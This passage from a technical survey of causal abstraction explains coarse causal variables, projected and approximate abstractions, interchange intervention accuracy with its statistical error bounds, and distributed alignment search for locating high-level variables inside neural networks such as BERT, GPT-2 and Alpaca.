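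Chalupka and colleagues tested the approach on simulated images of bars. They used the theorem to label the observed images and trained a small neural network on the labels. Then they used the network to find the smallest change to an image that should switch its effect on or off, checked the altered images against the true rule, and added the results to the training data. Almost 40% of the alterations failed at first, but after 20 rounds only about 6% did, and the system had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones. Labelling the images with the theorem took few experiments, but controlling the behaviour reliably took many more, on images unlike those in the original data.

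*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), a later paper by the same three researchers, generalises the theorem to systems in which the effect also needs coarsening. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

A causal partition is specific to the outcome it was built for. In the second cholesterol example, total cholesterol is the right coarse variable for heart disease, but the other disease depends on HDL alone. A coarse variable that works for both must distinguish all four combinations. Merging combinations also requires their effects to be exactly equal. Faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference, rules out such equalities as coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines use a modified version that allows them.

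### The abstract invariance condition

Other methods start with a coarse variable and assume it is unambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give the example of a scientist who studies how restaurant meals affect body weight. She replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish (C, F and P) with its calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories, but she can model them as the same only if they affect weight equally.

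Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the general assumption as the abstract invariance condition. It applies to state maps that compute each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables. Whenever two low-level settings v and v′ have the same high-level description, so that τ(v) = τ(v′), the condition requires

τᵢ(fᵢ(v, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v′, u))

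for every group i and all exogenous inputs u. Here fᵢ(v, u) stands for the values that the low-level rules for group i produce when their causes take the values in v, and τᵢ is the part of the state map that translates this group. The sum violates the condition, because the rule for Y returns different values for (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The abstract invariance condition is stricter than the causal partition because it must hold for each input separately. Suppose the input is a fair coin flip. In one low-level state, Y is 1 on heads, and in another, Y is 1 on tails. Both states give Y = 1 half the time, so the causal partition merges them, but the abstract invariance condition does not allow this.

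If the condition holds, setting the coarse variable has one effect and the definitions of exact abstraction can apply. Outside artificial systems, researchers usually cannot check whether it holds, because they rarely know the true low-level rules. Xia and Bareinboim expect it to fail often when someone compresses data without considering it, since it fails whenever the discarded information affects a later variable. A coarse model that wrongly assumes the condition holds still returns a single number for each intervention, so the ambiguity is not visible in its output.

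### Projected abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim's alternative, the projected abstraction, keeps the ambiguous variable and redefines the intervention on it. A hard intervention on the coarse variable now corresponds to a soft intervention on the detailed system, which picks one of the compatible low-level states at random. When there are no hidden common causes, the chance of picking state c for a coarse value t is

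P(c | τ(c) = t, parents).

This is the proportion of c among the undisturbed states with that coarse value, given the values of the variable's causes. If (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally likely, setting T = 3 gives Y = 5 half the time and Y = 4 half the time, so Y averages 4.5. The high-level model needs an extra exogenous variable to record which state was picked, and Y then depends on both T and this variable. The formula works only for totals that the undisturbed system sometimes reaches. If X₁ and X₂ are always 0 or 1 without intervention, a total of 3 never occurs and the proportions are undefined.

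An insurance example shows why the causes matter. Two companies sell three plans, and customers on plans 1, 2 and 3 have their claims approved with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. A data scientist groups plans 1 and 2 together as "cheap". Plan 1 makes up 80% of the cheap plans the first company provides and 20% of those the second provides. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

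Xia and Bareinboim considered other definitions. Always interpreting "cheap" as plan 1, or always taking the highest possible approval rate, would be arbitrary. A more natural choice is to give each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway, but this doesn't specify which cheap plan to give customers who would have had the expensive one. It also makes the coarse variable and its effects depend on the same unobserved inputs, which makes causal effects harder to estimate from data.

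They prove that an algorithm can build a projected abstraction from any low-level model in their setting, where variables take finitely many values and there are no causal cycles. This abstraction agrees with the low-level model on every question about the coarse variables, including what would have happened to the same individual under a different intervention. The guarantee depends on the new meaning of the coarse interventions, so it does not remove the ambiguity in the original question.

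### What ambiguity does to the causal graph

In practice the low-level model is usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate coarse effects from data and a causal graph. The usual coarse graph has one node per group of variables and an arrow wherever some variable in one group directly affects a variable in another. In the insurance example, this graph is company → plan → approval, which implies that the company makes no difference to approval once someone sets the plan. The rates of 0.74 and 0.26 show that it does make a difference.

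Xia and Bareinboim correct the graph by adding links around each coarse variable X that merges values with different effects:

- If Z causes X and X causes Y, they add an arrow from Z to Y.
- If X causes both Z and Y, they add a hidden common cause of Z and Y.
- If Z and X share a hidden common cause and X causes Y, they add one between Z and Y and another between X and Y.

They repeat these steps to account for the new links. In the insurance example, this adds an arrow from company to approval. With cholesterol, the make-up of a medium total affects both heart disease and the other disease, so the two diseases remain related after someone sets the total. The added links are enough to make the graph correct, and Xia and Bareinboim prove that in general none can be left out. They count a coarse effect as estimable only if standard methods can calculate it from the corrected graph and the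 coarsened data. More links make this harder, and a hidden common cause of X and Y can make it impossible to learn the effect of X on Y from observational data alone.

A test of the correction used coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit influenced the image, the image determined a colour label, and the coarse variable recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A generative model restricted to the usual coarse graph could not learn the right effect, however much data it had. A model with the corrected graph improved with more data, and had a lower error than a model that used the full images.

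In a second experiment, digit and colour were correlated, so that zeros were usually red and fives cyan. Setting the digit to 0 should produce zeros of all colours, whereas a cyan five should become a cyan zero when the question is how that same image would have looked as a zero. An earlier method did fairly well when it compressed each image to 16 numbers, but it failed with a single bit. The new method produced suitable images even from one bit, because it fills in the lost detail by sampling from images that compress to the same value. These tests used simple data with a known causal graph, so they provide little evidence about cases in which the graph is uncertain.

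### When the mixture changes

In a projected abstraction, the coarse effect depends on the frequencies of the underlying states. If p is the share of (1, 2) among states with a total of 3, the average of Y after setting T = 3 is 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rises from 4.5 to 4.9, even though the rule for Y stays the same.

The change can be much larger when the components have opposite effects. In the first cholesterol example, 12% of the population has a medium total because of high HDL and 32% because of high LDL. Setting the total to medium in these proportions gives a 61% chance of heart disease. If the share of people with high HDL rises from 20% to 50%, the same coarse intervention gives a 38% chance. A coarse model learned from the first population would therefore be wrong about the second, even though HDL and LDL have the same effects in both.

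Merging only states with the same effect avoids this problem, because the proportions within a class then make no difference. The proportions also make no difference if the abstract invariance condition holds. If a researcher wrongly assumes that it holds, the estimated effect still depends on the mixture of states in the data, but no variable in the model represents that mixture.

Even if the mixture is stable, the average may not describe any feasible intervention. A drug that produces a medium total cholesterol by raising HDL and lowering LDL gives a 10% chance of heart disease, whereas the projected answer is 61%. The projected answer is correct only if the intervention produces the different combinations of HDL and LDL in their natural proportions.

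## Measuring partial agreement

Most useful coarse models are slightly wrong. The ideal gas law does not describe any real gas perfectly, but people still use it to predict and control gases. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a coarse climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific. One of its temperature states corresponds to El Niño, an unusual warming of the ocean surface. The model's predictions were close to the detailed outcomes but not identical. Under the definitions of exact abstraction, this model fails just as a model that is wrong about everything does, so researchers need a way to measure how far a coarse model is from exact agreement.

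### The distance between two routes

In an exact abstraction, intervening and then coarsening gives the same state as coarsening first and then intervening. When these two routes give different states, Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the states are:

d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

Here u is the setting of the inputs, i is the intervention, and d is a distance between high-level states. The researcher chooses d and can give more weight to the variables that matter for her purpose. The error of the abstraction is the largest distance over all inputs and allowed interventions, using the input map τ_U that minimizes this maximum. If the error is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α is 0, this is the same as a τ-abstraction.

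Take the outcome Y = X₁ + 2X₂ again, where X₁ and X₂ can each be 0, 1 or 2. The total T = X₁ + X₂ does not determine Y, but the rule Y = 1.5T is a reasonable compromise. Setting X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2 gives Y = 5, and the coarse rule gives 4.5, so the distance is 0.5. The error depends on how much X₁ and X₂ differ:

| Difference between X₁ and X₂ | Number of settings | Error in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
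| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The worst-case error is 1. This bounds the error in every setting, but only two of the nine settings reach it. The average error over the nine settings is about 0.44, which is closer to what a user will normally see, but only if all nine are equally common.

Beckers and colleagues also define measures between these extremes. One averages over the inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Another gives the probability that the error reaches some threshold, for people who care only about serious mistakes. A third uses an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a coarse intervention. For example, someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this is very unlikely if they use a heater with a fan.

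If people who set T = 2 choose (1, 1) 90% of the time and otherwise choose (0, 2) or (2, 0), the expected error for T = 2 is 0.1. Totals of 1 and 3 always give an error of 0.5, so the error of the whole abstraction falls from 1 to 0.5. This measure lets a researcher keep an ambiguous coarse variable and count the ambiguity as part of the error.

Counting the arrows on which two causal models' graphs differ is a simpler way to compare them, but it would not distinguish Y = 1.5T from Y = 100T. Both rules have the same graph, and only one of them is a good approximation here.

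### Errors that add up

A chain of good approximations may not be a good approximation, even though a chain of exact transformations is always exact. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show this for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much a predicted probability distribution differs from a reference distribution. The divergence becomes very large when the prediction gives a tiny probability to something that often happens.

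In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room, which ranges from 1 to 100. The first simplification step removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. When someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the first step has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39. The total error is 1.52, which is more than their sum of 0.61. The detailed model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, while the final model almost never does. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

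They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of two distributions, then shows us an outcome drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the number of bits of information this outcome gives us about the coin, and the distance is its square root. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all hard interventions on the high-level variables. For each intervention, the researcher must specify a distribution over low-level ways to carry it out.

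If f is the first simplification and g is the second, then

error(f and g together) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

To see why, we can compare three predictions for one intervention on the coarsest model. Prediction A comes from the coarsest model. For prediction B, we translate the intervention into the middle model, run that model and translate the result back. For prediction C, we translate through the middle model to the detailed model, run that one and translate the result back the same way. A and B differ by at most error(g). B and C use the same translations between the coarsest and middle models, so they differ only in whether we run the middle model or the detailed one. At the middle level, that difference is at most error(f). The shared translations cannot increase it, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. The distance from A to C is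 therefore at most error(f) + error(g). For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores how far apart two values are. If the temperature is certain to be 20, a confident prediction of 21 has the same error as a confident prediction of 90. Rischel and Weichwald accept this because a distance that accounted for it would require the researcher to decide how much each coarse variable matters when she has just invented it. If she already knows what the model is for, she can test it on that task directly.

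Errors based on a distance between values can also add up, but only if the maps between levels never stretch distances. A map that converts metres into centimetres, for example, multiplies every numerical error by 100. For the same reason, Beckers and colleagues' bound on the error includes an extra factor when the approximation comes before the abstraction.

Additive errors also help when nobody has a perfect reference model. A team can estimate how well a model matches reality by asking someone to tell its samples apart from the results of real interventions. If the team then simplifies the model, the simplified version's distance from reality is at most the original model's distance plus the simplification error. The team can get this bound without running new experiments.

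### Interchange intervention accuracy

With neural networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a list D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)].

N(b, s) is the network's output on the base b when the chosen part is set to the value it has on the source s. H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the same operation on the matching variable. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and the sum is over all pairs in D. Pîslar and colleagues describe IIA as a special case of approximate abstraction. IIA compares only outputs and treats every mismatch as equally bad. Because it averages over D, a different list of pairs can give a very different score.

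For example, if a network adds three digits a, b and c by computing b + c first, a program that computes a + b first correctly predicts the network's output after an interchange for only 6.7% of random pairs of base and source inputs. But if the two inputs differ only in b, the wrong program gets a perfect score.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows a similar effect in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The coarse models are compressed versions of the network that reduce one hidden layer from 512 units to 256. Each test replaces a random selection of these units with their values from another image, makes the matching change in the original network, and compares the predicted digits:

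| How the coarse model reduces the layer | Agreement when it swaps 10% of units | Agreement when it swaps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the neurons whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merges neurons | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random neurons | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A report of 99% fidelity for the first model would be true of mild interventions and badly misleading about severe ones.

A score also means little without knowing what a useless hypothesis would get. In the same experiment, a fourth method that set neurons to zero scored about 0.105 when half the units were swapped, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give. The chance level is much higher for questions with two possible answers. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time. Their hypothesis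 that a certain part of the network holds the final answer got an IIA of about 78%.

If the three parts of the formula are independent, the answer is true 62.5% of the time, so a network that always answered "true" after the swap would get that score. If the chosen part of the network had no effect, the output would stay at the base's answer, which matches the source's answer for 53% of random pairs. The score of 78% is above both figures, but by less than it would be with ten possible answers. The choice of pairs also matters, because if base and source always had the same answer, a part with no effect would score 100%. A very flexible map between the network and the hypothesis can also produce a high score.

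Finally, IIA usually compares only the top answer. Two networks count as agreeing if one gives the digit 7 a probability of 99% and the other gives it 51%. When the coarse model produces probabilities, researchers can compare the whole distributions. In another test on handwritten digits, with half the units swapped, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports an agreement of 0.674 for the top answer and 0.578 for a score based on the KL divergence. The choice of score made no detectable difference when 20% or fewer of the units were swapped.

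### One score, two patterns of failure

Suppose a researcher tests the adding program on 100 pairs and the network's output differs from the program's on ten of them, so IIA is 90%. The failures could have no connection to the numbers in the pairs. Or they could be exactly the ten pairs in which the base has c = 0, perhaps because the network uses a different method when there is nothing left to add.

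In the scattered case, the program is correct on about 90% of inputs of every kind. In the clustered case, it is wrong whenever c = 0 and correct otherwise, so its IIA falls to 50% if half of the inputs in some later use have c = 0. The worst-case error does not distinguish the two cases either, since a single failure gives the maximum error. The researcher has to score each kind of input separately.

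The clustered failures are also more useful for improving the program, because they suggest adding a rule for c = 0, while scattered failures don't indicate what to change.

### Error bounds on a score

A score from a sample of pairs also has a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides methods for calculating it. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim is about and how common each one is. The true score is the average over this whole population, and each test is a random draw from it. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

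√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true score. For 95% confidence and 100 tests this is 13.6 percentage points, so the score of 90% is compatible with a true value as low as 76%. A margin of 5 points requires 738 tests.

This formula is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, since each check is another chance to be misled. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The resulting interval is valid however often the researcher checks, but it is wider, with a margin of 26 points after 100 tests.

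A second method gives narrower intervals when the results vary little. For each possible value of the true score, it tracks a hypothetical gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next results will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every value for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

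Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions where the coarse model seems likely to fail. They can draw, say, 70% of the tests from the stated population and choose the other 30% based on earlier results. They then weight each result to correct for the extra sampling, so the score still describes the stated population. For example, an intervention that comes up twice as often as it does in that population counts half as much.

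In the experiments on handwritten digits with 10% of units swapped, the betting method needed 64 tests to show that the model based on the most variable neurons had a fidelity of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. With half the units swapped, no compressed model reached 90%. In this harder test, the betting method showed that merging neurons was slightly better than keeping random ones, while the simpler method's margin was too wide to detect the difference.

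A separate experiment used GPT-2 small on sentences that have to end with the name of one of two people. Restoring the activations of 13 attention heads, small components of the attention layers, from an undamaged prompt recovered an average of 97% of the correct behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%. Restoring only 3 of these heads still recovered an average of 96%.

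Concentrating on suspected failures did not save tests. The table gives the median number needed in five runs of the digit experiment, with two different coarse models:

| How the interventions were chosen | To show fidelity is below 70% | To show it is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the stated population | 88 | 1,217 |
| With extra weight on influential neurons | 201 | 1,708 |
| With extra weight on past failures | 118 | 3,800 |

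The betting method's 95% intervals remained reliable under repeated checking. In 500 simulated evaluations, with the result checked after every ten tests, they contained the true score 96.6% of the time. Picking the best of 20 candidate models requires a further correction, such as allowing each model a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%.

These bounds cover only sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that the bounds cannot show whether the score measures the right thing or whether the coarse model has the right causal structure. An interval around 90% is also the same whether the failures are scattered or clustered.

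### Sorting inputs by how well the model explains them

Li and colleagues look for clusters of inputs directly. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that any remaining failures come from the explanation. They then find a part of the network that might hold the proposed variable. They test every pair of inputs in a sample and connect two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted outputs. They search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest possible group would take too long, so their algorithm starts from well-connected inputs and adds others one at a time. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

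In the logic task, the hypothesis worked well mostly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false, so the answer is just o₃. This suggests that the chosen part holds o₃ and not the full answer. The observed IIA supports this. If the part holds only o₃, the network gives the predicted output whenever the source's o₃ is true. When the source's o₃ is false, the output is the base's value of "o₁ and o₂", which equals the source's value 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues observed.

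They therefore added "o₁ and o₂" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which then separated out o₁. The result supports the formula as written over (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

A second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten people who each fill a container with a liquid, then asked who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right sentence in the list and then looks up the name. Only 24% of input pairs agreed with this hypothesis in both directions. It worked well for the first three sentences and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. When Li and colleagues used these positions to select new inputs, IIA was 90%. Selecting inputs with a classifier based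 on features of the network's activations raised IIA to 98%, but the classifier's rule is harder to state.

Their third experiment shows that a high score within a group can be uninformative. They looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, that represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Copying the language from one city to another in the same group should change nothing, so a part with no effect would also score close to 100%. Li and colleagues do not count these high scores as success, and conclude that the part separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

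### Combining several simple models

Pîslar and colleagues respond to a middling score by using different high-level models for different inputs. For example, a combined model for summing three numbers, a, b and c, might add a and b first when a is at most 3, b and c first when a is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when a is larger. Each input activates only the variables of the model assigned to it.

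The trivial model adds all three numbers at once. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so it fits the network perfectly but does not show how the network computes that answer. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combination as the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. A researcher can then choose a minimum IIA and look for the strongest combination that meets it.

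The algorithm for combining candidate models first calculates how well each one does on every pair of inputs. For each candidate, it then adds inputs to a group, starting with those that agree best with the others, and stops before the group's average agreement falls below the minimum. It keeps the candidate with the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats the process with the rest. Inputs that no candidate explains well enough are assigned to the trivial model.

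They tested this on layer 7 of the GPT-2 small network that adds three numbers, where no single way of adding fitted well. Combinations covered more inputs than single models when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With a minimum IIA of 100%, one combination covered 75% of inputs, while the models in it covered at most 50% each. Another combination covered 88%, while its models covered less than 50% each. With a minimum of 80%, single models already covered every input.

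Strength does not measure how many models a combination contains or how complicated the division of inputs is. This matters a great deal for the logical task, where a list assigning each of the 64 inputs to one of two models is as long as a complete table of the correct true-or-false answers. A combination simplifies the network only if a short rule describes which inputs go to which model, such as "a is at most 3" or "the sentence is near the start or end of the list".

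Dividing the inputs also removes tests, because the algorithm scores only pairs in which both inputs belong to the same group. If they belong to different groups, the variable to be copied has no value in the source run. Using two equal groups removes half of all random pairs, and using ten removes 90%. If every input has its own group, the combination scores 100% because the only remaining tests pair each input with itself.

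The logic experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by using the groups only as a step towards a better model. Once "o₁ and o₂" is its own variable, one formula covers both groups and also predicts the result when the base comes from one group and the source from the other.

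## Finding a proposed causal model inside a neural network

Testing a proposed model requires searching for its variables inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". A low score can mean that the model is wrong or that the search missed the right part of the network.

### Searching one location at a time

Early experiments tested a list of locations in the network one by one. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their high-level model compares matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and combines these comparisons step by step until it covers the whole sentences. Each intermediate comparison is a variable that BERT might compute.

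Any location in BERT could hold any of these variables, and testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers tested only the activations above the words in the relevant phrases and above two special markers. For each location, they took 1,000 examples and used every ordered pair as base and source, for a million interchanges. Interchanges of the comparison between the two objects worked best in the fourth layer, above the adjective that describes the first sentence's object. Probes could recover the same comparison from nearly every location, but interchanges worked at only a few.

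These experiments swapped the entire activation at a text position, so they couldn't separate two variables stored at the same position. Searching smaller groups of neurons quickly becomes impossible as the number of neurons grows. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing every way to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For 32 of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer, they estimate 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

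### A variable spread over two neurons

Even an unlimited search over groups of neurons can fail. Suppose a network adds three numbers with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b + c
h₂ = a + b − c
output = h₁

The hypothesis is that the network computes S = a + b and then Y = S + c. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 7), replacing the base's S with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12.

| What we swap | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
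|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| h₁ | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| h₂ | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Both neurons | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

No group of neurons gives 12 when swapped. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 always equals a + b, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 always equals c. We take (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 9 from the source and keep (h₁ − h₂)/2 = 3 from the base. Converting back gives h₁ = 9 + 3 = 12 and h₂ = 9 − 3 = 6, so the output is 12. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. However, the swap relies on h₂, which the output ignores, and such swaps can mislead us about how a network works.

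The rival hypothesis, R = b + c and Y = a + R, has no such solution. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) both produce the hidden state (16, 2), but b + c is 12 for the first and 11 for the second. With the base (1, 2, 3), the rival hypothesis therefore predicts outputs of 13 and 12. A swap uses only the hidden state, so it gives the same output for both sources and at least one prediction fails, which means that no map, however flexible, can locate b + c in this layer.

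### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a combination of neurons like (h₁ + h₂)/2 by gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network. Choose a location in it, such as one layer at one text position, and a number of coordinates k for each high-level variable.
2. Draw a base and a source input. Swap the variable in the high-level model and record the resulting output as the label.
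3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the activations at the chosen location by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the activations without changing lengths or angles.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source. A second variable uses the next k coordinates.
5. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
6. Calculate the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the label. Adjust R to reduce this loss.
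7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

For one variable, steps 3 to 5 change the activation to

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. The remaining coordinates hold any other variables, as well as activity that has no effect on the network's behaviour, for which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reserves a separate subspace.

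In the adder, R amounts to choosing the angle of one direction, measured from the h₁ axis. For the base and source above, swapping along different directions gives these outputs:

| Angle | 0° (only h₁) | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° (only h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 16 | 14.4 | 12 | 9.4 | 6 |

The output changes smoothly with the angle, so gradient descent can reach 45°, the direction of h₁ + h₂. One pair is not enough, because an angle of about −34° also gives 12. If the source is (4, 5, 3), that angle gives 7.4, while 45° still gives the correct 12.

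DAS can use any invertible map that gradient descent can train, including non-linear ones, but the 2023 paper used only orthogonal matrices. The researcher still has to choose the location and k.

### Training the network to fit the model

Interchange intervention training uses the same loss to train the network's weights. The researcher decides in advance where each variable should be, then trains the network until swaps at those locations have the predicted effects.

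| Method | What stays fixed | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | Network and high-level model | Map between them |
| Interchange intervention training | Map and high-level model | Network |

For example, someone could choose h₂ to hold a + b and train the adder until swapping h₂ alone gives 12. One solution is h₁ = c and h₂ = a + b, with h₁ + h₂ as the output. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so training on such pairs is ordinary training on the task.

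A high IIA after this training means that the network now fits the high-level model. It is not evidence about how the network added before training, since the same procedure could have made it compute b + c first. The method is useful for building a network with a particular structure. For example, Geiger and colleagues cite an application that gives language models a representation of single characters, although these models read text in longer pieces.

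### What the first searches found

The 2023 paper tested DAS on hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The researchers trained small networks with three hidden layers until they made no errors, then compared three hypotheses about the first layer. The table shows the best IIA for each, where guessing would give about 50%:

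| Proposed variables | DAS | Brute-force search over neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 99% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% |

In the second layer, the best score for the two matches together fell to 67%, and in the third to 53%, as expected if the network combines them into its answer. These scores were measured on the training pairs, but a rotation of 32 neurons has only 496 free parameters, so it could hardly have memorised 640,000 pairs. Each search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

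A subspace can score highly and still be misinterpreted, so Geiger and colleagues also looked inside the subspaces they had found. They trained a second rotation within the subspace for "the left pair matches" to test whether that subspace contained the identity of the first object. IIA was only 51%, which suggests that the network had kept the result of the comparison and discarded the objects' identities.

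The same check gave a different result for a version of BERT that compares two sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed variable, whether one word implies the other, had an IIA of 100% in layer 9. But a second rotation within the variable's subspace found the identity of one of the words with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore held the two words themselves. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that BERT had already computed the relation.

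Networks with random weights cannot do the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

### Learning the size of the subspace

In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, DAS should in principle run once for every possible k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. If a variable's subspace lies between the boundaries b₁ and b₂, rotated coordinate i receives the weight

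m(i) = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new coordinate is m(i) times the source's value plus (1 − m(i)) times the base's. When β is large, the swap is gradual, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. During training β shrinks towards 0, until each coordinate is either swapped completely or left alone.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if a price was between two limits. It gave the right answer 85% of the time. They tested four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

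| Proposed variables | Peak IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | At least 85% | About 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | At least 85% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | About 72% | About 60% |
| The two limits as a single interval | About 72% | About 60% |

The scores of 72% are only 12 percentage points above the 60% that a random rotation gives. The two successful hypotheses are compatible, since one contains the other's variable. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit separately, and report that the result held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

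The rotation had 16.8 million entries, far more than in the equality experiment. Wu and colleagues tested only 7 of the 32 layers and reported the best of three training runs. The search could therefore fail to find a variable that is there, as they acknowledge.

### A shared benchmark

HyperDAS (2025) trains a second network to choose the text positions that a researcher would otherwise have to test one by one, according to Muratore and Mathis's *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026). It still requires an executable high-level model and a label for every pair of inputs.

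The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), also from 2025, lets researchers compare search methods on the same networks and tasks. Muratore and Mathis reproduce its published scores and add random subspaces for comparison. The table gives the IIA at the best layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

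| Variable | Random subspace | Whole activation | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 33% | 77% | 84% | 65% | 93% |
| Letter of that option | 28% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| Carry when adding two-digit numbers | 26% | 35% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
| Continent of a city | 62% | 62% | 71% | 72% | 85% |

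The letter is the easiest variable, because copying the whole activation from a late layer copies the finished answer. DAS has the clearest advantage for the position and the continent, which the network has to keep separate from other information. DAS does badly on the carry in Gemma but reaches 65% in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where a random subspace again gets 26%. The carry scores differ between versions of the benchmark, and the table uses the latest version.

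### Matching effects before training a map

DAS trains separate rotations for each candidate location, and in a large network most of this training is wasted. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports that using DAS to search the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for the two multiple-choice variables took about eight and a half hours. Their method first compares the effects of simple swaps, which requires no gradient descent.

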